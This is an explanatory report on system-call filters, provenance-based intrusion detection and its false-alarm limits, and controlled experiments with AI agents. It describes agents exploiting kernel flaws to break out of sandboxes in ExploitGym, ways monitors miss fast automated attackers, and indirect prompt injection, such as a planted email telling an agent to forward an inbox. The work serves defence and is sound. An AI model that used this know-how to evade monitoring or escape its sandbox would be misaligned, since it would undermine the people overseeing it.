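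A filter can block most system calls and still miss most flaws. The compiler-generated filter for Nginx blocked 70 percent of system calls but only 32 percent of the flaws, which suggests that the calls it had to allow account for a disproportionate share of them.

Canella and colleagues also ran a filtered Nginx on a real website for six months. It handled around 100,000 requests, or about 550 a day, without attempting a forbidden system call. This shows that the filter did not disturb ordinary use on that one site. The trial gives little evidence about rarely used functions and no evidence of whether the filter would stop an attacker.

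DeMarinis and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 30,398 programs from the Linux distribution Debian. The median program needed 90 of 347 calls, and the most demanding needed 215. For each of 23 known kernel flaws, they calculated the percentage of programs that could still reach it under a filter. Ten flaws, including several behind the calls for network connections, were within reach of more than half the programs. Eight were within reach of fewer than one program in 200. On average, about 31 percent of programs could still reach a given flaw. This result is hard to compare with Chestnut's much worse one for large applications, because the catalogues of flaws differ and about 65 percent of Debian's programs never accept a network connection.

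Filters can also help when there is no kernel flaw. About 45 percent of the Debian programs never start another program, so a filter can stop an attacker who takes over one of them from starting others. Chestnut's binary method blocked this for 14 of its 18 applications, including Nginx.

### Counts for containers

Ghavamnia and colleagues' tool, Confine, analyses whole containers. It monitors a container for 30 seconds to identify which programs start, then analyses those programs statically. To match vulnerabilities with system calls, they found the kernel function that each vulnerability's patch changed and worked out which system calls lead to that function.

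The Confine paper tested its system call filter on 150 container images from Docker Hub, a public library. Confine disabled at least 145 of 326 system calls in about half of the images, while Docker's default filter disables 49. The paper reports that this neutralised 51 vulnerabilities beyond the 25 that the default filter already covered.

The count of 51 includes every flaw that Confine blocked in at least one image. Twenty-six of these flaws are reached through ioctl, a general-purpose system call for controlling devices, and only one of the images could run without it. Confine blocked two others in only one image each. The study's figures for each flaw add up to an average of about 13 of the 51 blocked per image.

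Kang and colleagues compared Confine with their own tool, BEACON, on 71 images and a list of 45 flaws. On average, Confine's filters protected about 60 percent of the images from a given flaw, while BEACON's policies, based on observed runs, protected about 86 percent. BEACON's shorter lists of allowed calls explain only part of the difference, because it also drops Linux capabilities that the container did not use, which Confine does not attempt. Four of the flaws require the capability to send raw network packets. Confine protected almost no images from these flaws because a network program has to keep the call that opens a connection, whereas BEACON protected 70 of the 71 by removing the capability. The four flaws account for about a third of the gap between the two averages. An administrator who sets up a filter but leaves the default Linux capabilities in place would not get the protection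 that comes from removing them.

BEACON's higher score also holds only if the trial runs covered everything the container will ever need to do. The list of flaws has 43 distinct entries, because two appear twice, and none has a catalogue number later than 2019. It includes 19 of sysfilter's 23 flaws, and many of its other entries appear in Confine's results, so the studies are not independent samples. They also do not always agree on the facts. DeMarinis and colleagues list one 2018 flaw under the call that starts a program, while Kang and colleagues list it under a call that waits for a child process to finish. BEACON gets a full score for that flaw, which is unlikely to be correct if the first attribution is right, because a container has to start a program.

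*SysComb* (2026) tests system-call filters that change as a program moves between states, such as from starting up to serving requests. These filters protected better than a single fixed filter against 17 of 45 recent kernel flaws. Across nine applications, they also blocked 17 system calls that attackers' code often makes in 72.8 percent of cases, compared with 55.9 percent for fixed filters.

### Inherited filters

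Because child processes inherit filters, a program that starts others needs a looser filter than its own work requires. In an example from DeMarinis and colleagues, a program that needs 4 calls starts another that needs 16. Together they use 18 different calls, so the first program's filter must allow all of them. Two commands of the version control program git failed under Chestnut for this reason, until the researchers added the missing calls to the parent's list.

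*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) measured how many system calls programs in a set of benchmark scripts had to allow beyond those they needed. Bash, which runs the scripts, needs 84 calls itself, but in an audio-processing benchmark it had to allow 173 because it started three other programs. In the worst case, a small utility that needed 51 calls had to allow 109. The extra calls usually included some that appear in real exploits.

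They propose replacing filters instead of accumulating them. Each program file carries its own filter, and when the program starts, the kernel installs that filter in place of the one that came with the previous program. A cryptographic signature ties the filter to the file, so an attacker cannot attach a looser one. Any filter that a developer installed by hand stays in force, as it does now.

The exchange reduces the excess to zero, but only because Gaidis and colleagues define excess as anything beyond what the program needs on its own. They also count system calls rather than flaws or attacks. Exchanging filters might also let an attacker who controls one program start another with a broader filter, which inheritance prevents. The attacker would still have to take over the new program before they could make its calls freely.

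### Weighting calls by their use in exploits

In *SecQuant* (2022), Jang, Song and colleagues tried to measure how useful each system call is to attackers. They collected 298 exploit programs for the Linux kernel and listed the system calls in each. Frequency alone was misleading, because the most common calls were ones that ordinary programs also make, such as closing a file or exiting.

They therefore borrowed a method from search engines, which treat a word as more informative if few documents contain it. If a call appears in n of N exploits, its rarity is

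log(N / (n + 1)) / log N.

Among 298 exploits, a call that appears in 3 scores 0.76 and one that appears in 149 scores 0.12. The researchers multiply this score by the severity of the flaw and by a measure of how consistently exploits for the same flaw use the call. The call's weight is the average of these products over all the exploits that contain it.

Next they made these calls inside eight container set-ups and recorded which ones reached the host's kernel. In ordinary containers, 92 to 96 percent did, compared with about 20 percent in gVisor and in Kata Containers, which runs each container in a microVM. Adding up the weights gave gVisor and Kata exposure scores 4.2 to 7.5 times lower than those of ordinary containers.

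Jang and colleagues describe this as "4.2 to 7.5 times more secure", but it is a ratio of scores, not of break-ins. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement that when a sandbox responds to one call by making several different ones on the host, those should count at a tenth of their normal weight. The weights can be based on very little evidence. The highest, for capset, a call that changes a process's Linux capabilities, comes from a single maximum-severity flaw catalogued in 2000. The method also leaves out flaws in gVisor's own code and in the hypervisor.

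The 20 percent figure is more reliable because it comes from direct measurement. It supports the US security agencies' view that a virtual machine isolates a workload better than a container. However, the ordinary containers in the test let nearly every call through, so the result does not show how much protection a virtual machine adds to a container with a tight filter. The advantage also changes from version to version. Over four and a half years, gVisor's exposure tended to rise, while Kata's fell.

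### From blocked flaws to stopped attackers

An attacker needs only one kernel flaw that the filter leaves open. Chestnut's compiler method blocked 38 percent of flaws for larger applications. At that rate, if the chances are independent, a filter has about a 14 percent chance of blocking both of two unrepaired flaws known to the attacker, and less than a 1 percent chance of blocking all of five. At the 84 percent that Chestnut achieved for BusyBox, the chance of blocking all five is 42 percent. The chances are not actually independent, because several flaws may lie behind the same system call, but the calculation shows why a filter is more valuable when flaws are repaired promptly and less valuable against an attacker that can find new ones automatically.

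Some flaws can be reached through system calls that programs cannot do without. All but one of the Debian programs that DeMarinis and colleagues analysed needed at least 40 calls, if only to load their libraries. One flaw in Kang and colleagues' list can be reached through write, the call that programs use to save or send data, and neither tool protected any image from it. Attackers who expect a filter can concentrate on calls like these, and Google's kernel bounty data give some idea of how often they succeed.

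The counts also give every flaw equal weight. Ghavamnia and colleagues blocked seven flaws in more than 130 of their images, but they classify only one of the seven as a way to gain privileges. Two of the others only let an attacker disrupt the machine, which doesn't help the attacker get from a container to the host.

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw disclosed on 29 April 2026, shows how a general-purpose filter can miss a serious vulnerability. It lets an ordinary user become root and affects every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since 2017, according to *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* reports that neither the default container filter nor Kubernetes' "Restricted" security standard blocked it.

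An attacker reaches the code vulnerable to Copy Fail by opening a particular type of socket. Almost every server needs sockets to communicate over a network, so a filter that checks only the system call's number would have to allow them all. But the socket type is passed as a plain number, so a filter that also checks arguments can block only that type. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* recommends blocking it for untrusted workloads, to limit container escapes even before the host's kernel is patched. A later version of *Confine*, tested on 27 Docker images, generates rules for arguments as well as system calls.

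Filters tailored to each program might have done better than the default against Copy Fail. The published exploit used a second, less common call, which BEACON's policies blocked in all 71 images, but someone might have rewritten the exploit to avoid that call.

Copy Fail also raises the question of whether AI will change which flaws people find. *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, by the security company Antiy, attributes the discovery to a human researcher who chose which part of the kernel to examine and worked with an AI platform. The Chestnut, sysfilter, Confine and BEACON studies counted only flaws from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show whether AI-assisted searches find flaws behind the same system calls. If such searches find more flaws in heavily used code, filters will block a smaller share of flaws than these studies suggest.

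None of the counts covers attacks that do not exploit the kernel. Canella and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over a privileged program that is allowed to open and write files, the filter will not stop them from adding their own login key. The filter also will not protect customers' uploads or stored credentials that the program can already read.

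## Monitoring system calls and process ancestry: how it works and how well it detects attacks

A system call filter has to allow the calls a program needs, even after an attacker takes over the program. Monitoring records those calls so that software or a person can look for signs of an attack. The records are far more useful if they include each process's ancestry, because events that are ordinary on their own can form a very unusual chain.

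### Where the records come from

Linux has a built-in audit system. An administrator lists the system calls and files to watch, the kernel writes a record whenever a process uses one of them, and a background program called auditd saves the records. Newer sensors use eBPF, an extended form of the BPF language that seccomp filters use, to attach small programs to chosen points inside the kernel. The kernel checks each program before accepting it. Falco and Tetragon are open-source sensors that work this way. Falco compares events with a list of rules and sends an alert when one matches, while Tetragon can also kill a process that breaks a rule. Windows has Event Tracing for Windows, which reports when processes start and stop and how they use files and the network.

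All the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so one sensor can cover them all, though it usually cannot see the processes inside a virtual machine. The sensor also depends on the kernel being sound. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption and does not cover attacks on the kernel or on the audit logs. Defenders therefore send the records to another machine as soon as they can, which at least preserves the records from before an attacker took over the kernel.

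Milajerdi and colleagues report that a single machine can produce tens of millions of events a day, of which typically far less than 0.01 percent belong to an attack. Collecting and storing this much data is expensive, and finding the attack in it is the main difficulty for every detector described below.

### Rebuilding the lineage

When a process starts, the sensor records its process ID, its parent's process ID, the program and the time. If an attacker exploits the file-handling worker described earlier, which uses a separate process to parse each upload, the sensor might record the following.

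| Time | Process | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:07 | 412, parser | 310, worker | Starts and reads a customer's upload |
| 10:04:08 | 413, shell | 412, parser | Starts |
| 10:04:09 | 413, shell | 412, parser | Connects to an outside address |

A shell is a program that runs typed or scripted commands. Administrators and maintenance scripts start shells all day, and many programs contact outside addresses, so a rule that flagged either event alone would raise constant false alarms. But a parser doesn't need to start a shell, and a shell that descends from a parser doesn't need to contact an unknown server. A rule that matches the whole chain would seldom fire unless somebody had exploited the parser.

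Operating systems reuse process numbers, so to rebuild a chain of processes, the sensor has to combine each number with a start time or assign its own identifier. If a parent exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent, and the original link is lost unless the sensor saved it when the child started. A sensor that only lists the running processes every few seconds will miss any that start and finish between listings.

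A provenance graph adds files and network connections to the process ancestry. *Are we there yet?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines each event as a subject, an operation and an object, such as "parser, read, upload". Subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and each operation is an edge pointing the way data or control moved.

The graph can connect processes that are not parent and child. For example, if the shell saves a program to disk and a scheduled job runs it an hour later, the new process descends from the scheduler in the process tree, but the graph also links it to the shell through the saved file. An analyst can follow the edges backwards from an alarm to find how the attacker got in, and forwards to find what else the attacker reached.

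The graph can also connect unrelated events. A browser that stays open all day receives data from hundreds of sites and saves many files, but the sensor does not record which site supplied which file. The graph therefore has to link every output to all earlier inputs as possible causes. Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019) call this dependency explosion in *NODOZE*. In a company network where they staged an attack, the graph behind an average alert had about 2,000 nodes.

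### Rules and models of normal behaviour

Some detectors use expert-written rules that describe known attack steps. Others learn what is normal on a machine and flag departures from it. Learned models can catch attacks that nobody has described, but they also tend to flag harmless activity that is new.

An influential early model came from Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, who used nothing but the order of a program's system calls. Their method moves along a normal run and lists which calls follow which, at each distance up to k places ahead. It then makes the same comparisons on a new run and counts the pairs missing from the list. A run of L calls contains

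k(L − (k + 1)/2)

such pairs. In their example, a program makes eight calls and k is 3, which gives 18 pairs. Changing the fourth call produces four pairs that are not on the list, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22 percent.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, the mail program that the Morris worm had exploited eight years earlier. They sent it 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct normal pairs. They then recorded successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program. With a window of 11 calls, the mismatch rates in these attacks ranged from 0.3 to 5.3 percent.

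A harmless mistake, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, scored 2.3 percent, higher than three of the seven attack recordings. No single threshold would have caught every attack and ignored the loop. The messages used to test normal behaviour were also largely the ones used to build the list, and Forrest and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server. The experiment shows that attacks can disturb the order of system calls, but it does not provide a realistic false alarm rate. The researchers also expected the method to miss an intruder who logged in as another user.

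### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a machine produces ten million events a day and 50 of them belong to an attack. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of harmless events will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 50 malicious events, the share of its alarms that are real is

50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 0.048,

or less than 5 percent. This share is the detector's precision. Its recall, the share of malicious events it catches, is a perfect 100 percent in this example.

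More generally, if a fraction p of events is malicious, the recall is r and the false alarm rate is f, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on f. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the detector could flag at most one harmless event in 200,000. This is called the base-rate problem because it comes from how rare attacks are.

Judging chains of events instead of single events can reduce false alarms because there are fewer chains than events. If the ten million events form 20,000 chains and one of them is the attack, a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent produces two false alarms and one real alarm. But a chain gives a detector more chances to find something odd than a single event does, so the detector may not be able to keep the rate that low. Even at that rate, a company with 300 such machines would get 600 false alarms a day.

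### Results from the DARPA exercises

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, produced most of the public test data through its Transparent Computing programme. In the programme's exercises, a team of professional attackers broke into a simulated company network while also generating normal activity such as web browsing and email. Other teams recorded everything the processes did. A related DARPA programme, OpTC, covered 500 Windows machines over seven days of harmless activity, followed by three days that included attacks. In the recordings that *Kairos* (2023) analyses, attacks account for 0.003 to 0.16 percent of the edges in the provenance graphs.

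HOLMES, the detector that Milajerdi and colleagues built, uses rules. Each rule describes one step of an attack, and many apply only if data or control has passed from an earlier suspicious step. HOLMES divides an attack into seven stages, from the first compromise to the removal of traces. It gives each stage a severity s, from 1 if it has found nothing to 10 for a critical step, and combines them as

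score = s₁^1.1 × s₂^1.2 × … × s₇^1.7.

A chain scores far higher than its parts because the severities multiply. An isolated critical step can score at most about 50, while the chain in one test attack scored more than 1.1 million. In that attack, a browser saved a file, the file ran and connected to an outside server, and a shell descended from that process began examining the machine.

Across nine recorded attacks, the lowest score was 608, for an incomplete attack that did no harm. The highest score for harmless activity was 338. Milajerdi and colleagues used these results to set a threshold for a live two-week exercise in which they did not know the attacks in advance. They chose 1,378 to allow for attacks that spread between machines, though at that threshold the incomplete attack would not have raised an alarm. They observed no missed attacks during the exercise, but administrators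 who logged in from unfamiliar addresses set off some false alarms.

UNICORN compresses the growing provenance graph into fixed-size summaries, learns what these look like during normal operation, and raises an alarm when a new summary does not resemble them. *UNICORN* (2020) reports that the system caught every attack in three DARPA datasets, with a precision of 0.98 to 1.0.

Its developers then staged two harder attacks of their own on a server that builds software. Precision fell to 0.85 and 0.75, and recall to 0.96 and 0.80. The developers suggest this was partly because the DARPA attackers left traces while looking for weaknesses, whereas the new attacks began with full knowledge of the target.

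Even those lower figures benefit from a high base rate of attacks, because each round of testing used 25 recordings of attacks and 25 of normal operation. A precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.96 imply about four false alarms among the 25 normal recordings, a false-alarm rate of roughly 17 percent. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, if only one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be real.

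Kairos uses a neural network to predict each event from the history of the process and the file or connection involved. It treats badly predicted events as suspicious and groups them into 15-minute windows. In seven DARPA datasets, it flagged every window that contained an attack, with a precision between 0.44 and 0.82. It also flagged about 1.5 percent of the harmless windows, which would be about 1.4 false alarms in a day without attacks.

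*Kairos* gives a second set of results in which some of these false alarms count as correct. In one dataset, for example, the attacker compromised a web server, and Kairos kept flagging it after it went back to serving ordinary requests. The adjustment is reasonable, since a compromised server deserves suspicion, but the developers made it by hand after seeing the results. Other false alarms came from a program that was not in the training data, and they stopped once the developers retrained the model on it.

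### False alarms in working companies

Dong and colleagues interviewed ten security managers at companies that make or use detection tools, then surveyed a wider group of security engineers. The managers all preferred detectors based on provenance graphs because the graphs made alarms easier to understand. But most said their teams or customers had a fixed number of analysts, who could handle only so many alarms a day. The limits that survey respondents gave most often were fewer than 0.1 alarms per machine per day and fewer than 50 nodes to examine for each alarm.

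Dong and colleagues then ran three detectors on records from more than 300 machines belonging to ten customers of a security company. The third, ProvDetector, learns which paths through the graph are normal and flags rare ones.

| | Alarms per machine per day | Graph nodes per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' target | Under 0.1 | Under 50 |
| HOLMES | 12.1 | 81 |
| ProvDetector | 56.3 | 5 |
| UNICORN | 0.13 | 17,853 |

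None of the three met both targets. At 12.1 alarms per machine per day, 300 machines would produce 3,630 alarms a day. UNICORN would produce about 39, but each would cover a machine's whole graph, so the analyst would have little idea where to look. HOLMES may do better with rules written for a particular company, since Dong and colleagues rebuilt it from the rules in the original paper.

Other researchers accept that false alarms will occur and try to sort them automatically. Hassan and colleagues built NoDoze to rank alerts from another detector. It counts how often each event in an alert's graph has happened in the company before, gives rare events a high score, and spreads the scores along the graph's edges so that suspicious neighbours make an event more suspicious.

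The NoDoze paper illustrates the idea with two alerts from a staged attack on an office computer. In both, a process made an unusual connection to another machine. The first process descended from a file that an employee had downloaded from an unfamiliar website, and it went on to cause a rare burst of file changes. The second descended from a diagnostic tool that the support staff had fetched from the company's own store. The two connections looked much the same on their own, but NoDoze scored the first far higher because of the events before and after it.

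Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from five days of activity that included 50 staged attacks and malware infections. They estimate that a cut-off score would remove 84 percent of the 314 false alarms and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. About 50 false alarms would remain, roughly one for each real alert. That ratio depends on the unusually large number of staged attacks. On the day of the office attack, only one of the detector's more than 100 alerts was real, so removing false alarms at the same rate would still leave about 16 for each real one.

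The most sobering results come from *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five recent detectors on data from two commercial security services. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The five detectors averaged 61 percent on a real attack that used a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency and 57 percent on one that stole information. The best detector for each attack exceeded 90 percent, but the worst scored below 50 percent.

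Three of the five also flagged more than 23 percent of harmless activity on machines whose normal use kept changing. Xiao and colleagues devised a correction that cut this false-alarm rate from about 25 percent to about 10 percent. By the arithmetic above, even 10 percent would produce too many false alarms for anyone to pick out a real attack.

One of Xiao and colleagues' simpler experiments shows the trade-off between missing malicious nodes and flagging harmless ones. A Windows test machine had 44 malicious nodes among about 23,600. A detector called Magic found 32 of them but also flagged about 10,600 harmless nodes. Another, Orthrus, flagged only about three harmless nodes but found just one of the 44. One hit may be enough to start an investigation if the analyst can find the other 43 by following the graph. The experiment used each detector's published settings, so tuning might have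 improved both results.

### What the test data can show

The gap between these results and the near-perfect scores in earlier papers comes partly from how researchers ran their tests. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, rebuilt eight leading detectors in one framework and found that a simple neural network matched the best results on five of seven DARPA datasets. In *PIDSMAKER*, a later paper on the framework, Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) explain that earlier studies prepared, divided and labelled the same data differently, so their results weren't fairly comparable.

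A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on which nodes are labelled malicious. According to Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, some researchers labelled every node within two steps of an attack as malicious. Others included everything that descended from a compromised process, or everything that happened in the same period. A detector could then be scored as correct for flagging a harmless file that happened to be near the attack. When their team checked the DARPA datasets by hand, they found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each, where earlier studies had labelled thousands.

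The simple detector, Velox, mostly ignores the shape of the graph. For each event, it uses the text describing the two nodes, such as a program's command and a file's path, to predict the type of system call that connects them. It treats events it predicts poorly as suspicious. Bilot and Pasquier did not expect text alone to reveal the attacks so well, and they ask whether the DARPA data is realistic. Other researchers had already found that its background activity is artificial and its attacks too conspicuous.

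Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, listed the program names and paths that appeared during training, then flagged any process whose name or path was not on the list. They compared this method with four learned detectors on four DARPA datasets, using alarm thresholds they set without looking at the test data. The list had the highest F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, on all four datasets.

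The list won, but its F1 scores were low, ranging from 0.006 to 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1. On Theia, the dataset where it did best, about 18 percent of the processes it flagged belonged to the attack. Guerra and colleagues do not recommend the list as a defence, because an attacker can often work entirely with programs that are already on the machine.

The researchers also measured how much useful information each dataset contains. In one, nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 different command strings. In another, the command is missing for about 97 percent of processes. A detector that studies commands can learn little from such data, so a tie between a simple detector and a complex one is weak evidence of how they would compare elsewhere. The Theia dataset is much more complete, with 87 percent of its descriptive fields filled in. With a lower alarm threshold, the researchers' own complex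 model, Theseus, reached an F1 score of 0.62 on Theia, more than twice the list's 0.27. But they found that threshold by trying several on the test data, which a defender could not do before an attack.

Simpler detectors do as well as complex ones on most of the public data, and they run faster. The Theia result suggests that complex models may still be worth the slower speed where the records are detailed. The DARPA data is also a poor guide to ordinary use. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of each process's activity in the test period was new. In one DARPA exercise, over 96 percent of processes had less than 20 percent new activity. On a real machine, only about 65 percent of processes did, and about one in five had entirely new activity.

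### Automated attackers

Many of these detectors are designed to catch patient human intruders. Milajerdi and colleagues cite a case in which attackers stayed in their victims' networks for an average of about a year, which leaves plenty of time for an investigation. An AI agent may need only minutes. If it takes one step every five seconds, it takes 180 steps in one of Kairos's 15-minute windows. Triage based on provenance can then add more than a minute per alert before an analyst has looked at anything, according to *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024).

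Detection can still be early enough if it catches one of the first steps. In one of UNICORN's software-server scenarios, the detector flagged half the attacks when the malicious package arrived and all of them right after it was installed. Software then has to stop the attack within seconds, for instance by killing the process or revoking its credentials, because people can't respond that fast.

Automatic response is practical only if false alarms are very rare. If software killed a process at every HOLMES alarm in Dong and colleagues' data, it would interrupt each machine about 12 times a day. A narrow rule, such as killing any shell that a parser starts, carries much less risk because the parser does one job and never needs a shell. Similarly, *UNICORN* notes that learned models work best on servers that do the same work every day and worst on workstations. An analyst still has to review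 broader, less certain alarms before any response.

AI agents also tend to start a new process for each command, which produces many short-lived processes. These share an ancestor, which helps an investigator link them, but having so many may make learned detectors less accurate. The five detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 87 percent on the Windows test machine but only 51 percent, about the same as guessing, on a Linux cloud machine. The researchers suggest this was partly because most of the Linux data recorded processes starting and stopping. The attack on the Linux machine was also stealthier, so the test does not show how much each factor contributed.

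If many agents attack in parallel from separate sandboxes, each produces a separate graph. HOLMES can join two graphs only if the sensors recorded data passing between them. Otherwise an analyst may see dozens of minor alarms and no sign that they belong to one attack. Attackers can also try to evade a learned detector by imitating normal behaviour, though *UNICORN* expects a whole graph to be harder to imitate than a sequence of system calls.

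A company's own AI agents create a harder problem, because a coding agent starts shells, downloads packages, reads configuration files and contacts outside addresses, much as an intruder would. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on a real user's computer instead of a freshly installed one, the average AUC on the Windows attack fell from 87 to 60 percent. They explain that the user, like the attacker, had downloaded files and made network connections, so the attack no longer stood out. Training a detector on a busy coding agent's activity would probably have a similar effect.

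Exceptions for trusted activity carry the same risk. Milajerdi and colleagues propose that HOLMES stop treating processes started after a successful login as untrusted. This would prevent the false alarms from administrators' remote logins, but it would also make an intruder with a stolen password harder to notice. Similarly, if a company exempts every process its coding agent starts, anyone who takes over the agent will be harder to notice.

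A narrower exception is safer. If each agent runs under its own account and the record shows which task started it, a rule can allow the shells and downloads that task needs and flag the rest. Process ancestry alone will not reveal that an attacker has hijacked the agent through a document it read, because the attacker's commands descend from the agent just as legitimate ones do. The provenance graph may still help, since it can show that the agent opened an unfamiliar file shortly before contacting a server it had never used.

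## Controlled experiments with AI agents

Researchers have run controlled experiments on AI agents both as intruders and as a company's own tools that an intruder has misled. In the first kind, the agent attacks software whose defences the researchers can switch on and off. In the second, the agent does ordinary work under restrictions while the researchers plant false instructions in the material it reads.

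### Agents that attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used the first design on 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It had two hours to turn these into a working attack. To prove success, it had to submit a secret that only unauthorised code could obtain. A second AI agent then checked that the attack had used the assigned flaw. The researchers ran the models without their usual safety filters. When they switched the filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.

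The first runs had the defences off. The researchers then turned on the standard defences and repeated the tasks each model had solved. For ordinary programs, these defences were random placement of code and data in memory, which makes addresses hard to predict, and a secret value that reveals when an attacker has overwritten part of the memory. V8 had random placement and a "heap sandbox", which stops corrupted data inside the engine from pointing directly at the rest of the program's memory.

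The kernel's memory layout was also randomised, and unprivileged processes were barred from creating user namespaces. User namespaces can help protect a machine, but a process that can create its own gains some Linux capabilities inside it, which let it reach kernel code it otherwise could not.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved without the defences, then how many of those it solved again with them.

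| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Four other models solved between 4 and 15 tasks without the defences and none with them. The defences stopped 94 percent of GPT-5.4's successful attacks but only 71 percent of Mythos Preview's, so they helped least against the strongest attacker. The method probably overstates the defences' effect, because each model had only one attempt per task and some successes would have failed on a second attempt even without the defences. The researchers also never retried the failed tasks, some of which a model might have solved with the defences in place.

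An agent that exploits an ordinary program or V8 gains only a foothold. The experiment did not vary the containers around these programs, so it does not show how far they would have limited the agent's next step. In the kernel tasks, the agent started in a sandbox with restricted Linux capabilities and had to exploit the kernel to read the secret. Models can therefore sometimes break out of a sandbox by attacking the kernel that enforces it, although these tasks did not require them to escape the surrounding virtual machine.

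A boundary also has to hold against attacks that have become quick and cheap. Successful runs by the two strongest models took less than an hour on average. Based on the researchers' cost estimates, GPT-5.5's attempts at all 898 tasks without the defences cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 per working attack. A company that leaves a published kernel flaw unpatched for weeks cannot rely on it being hard to exploit. When the researchers allowed six hours per task, Mythos Preview, the strongest model, kept solving more tasks, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

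Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 69 further tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 90, without using the assigned flaw. Sometimes the agent had decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for a new one. Some of the other flaws may already have been public, since the tasks use old versions of the software. Even so, a boundary that depends on blocking one known flaw is too weak against such an attacker, which strengthens the case for a second boundary built on different code.

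Wang and colleagues let their agents connect only to a short list of network addresses. This precaution was sensible, because the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during runs of the benchmark they used.

ExploitGym counts only complete successes. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far an agent gets, from reaching the flawed code to running code of its own. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark uses 41 V8 flaws with the default defences on. Partial progress matters because a skilled person could finish an attack that an agent has started.

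### Agents that somebody misdirects

In the second design, the attacker hides instructions in an email, a web page or a file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them with its own tools. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it requires no software flaw. If the agent can send email, for instance, the attacker can try to have it send the user's private messages to a stranger.

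The restrictions in these experiments operate between the model and its tools. An agent acts by producing a tool call, which names a tool and gives it some values, such as "send email" with an address and a message. A separate program checks the call against a policy and either passes it on or blocks it. This check does not depend on the model's judgement, so it still works even when the model follows the hidden instructions.

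In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) write such a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and can restrict the values passed to it, for example by allowing messages to only one address. Rules that forbid take priority over rules that allow, and the checking program refuses any call that no rule covers. After a refusal, the agent receives an explanation and can carry on with the rest of its task.

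### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

The filter generators described earlier could work out which system calls a program needs by examining its code. A general agent's code doesn't show what the agent will need because, as Christodorescu and colleagues argue, the task comes from the user's request. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the request requires, but they concede that this set may not be known in advance. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy that allows the actions needed for every task would be too loose to block attacks.

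Sometimes even the user's request does not show which permissions an agent will need. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs to read other emails and post a message, which nobody could have known from the request. But one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent receives both the to-do list and this instruction as text returned by a tool, so a rule that allows actions based on such text will let the attack through, while a rule that forbids them will block the user's task.

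Writing a policy for an agent's task can be difficult, but the difficulty varies a great deal between tasks. The request "Email Alice an update" contains nearly everything a policy writer needs to know. If the request is "do what this email asks", whoever wrote the email decides what the task is. The proposed solutions differ mainly in how they handle the second kind of request.

### Permissions set for each task

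Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. In the to-do list example, this policy allows only a search for the email named in the request. As the agent gathers more information, the language model can propose a new policy to replace the current one.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that P allows. If

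A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, and it takes effect immediately. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen beforehand. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. In the example, adding the Slack tool is an expansion. Restricting it to the user's own account afterwards is not. If the injected email persuades the language model to add the email-sending tool, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

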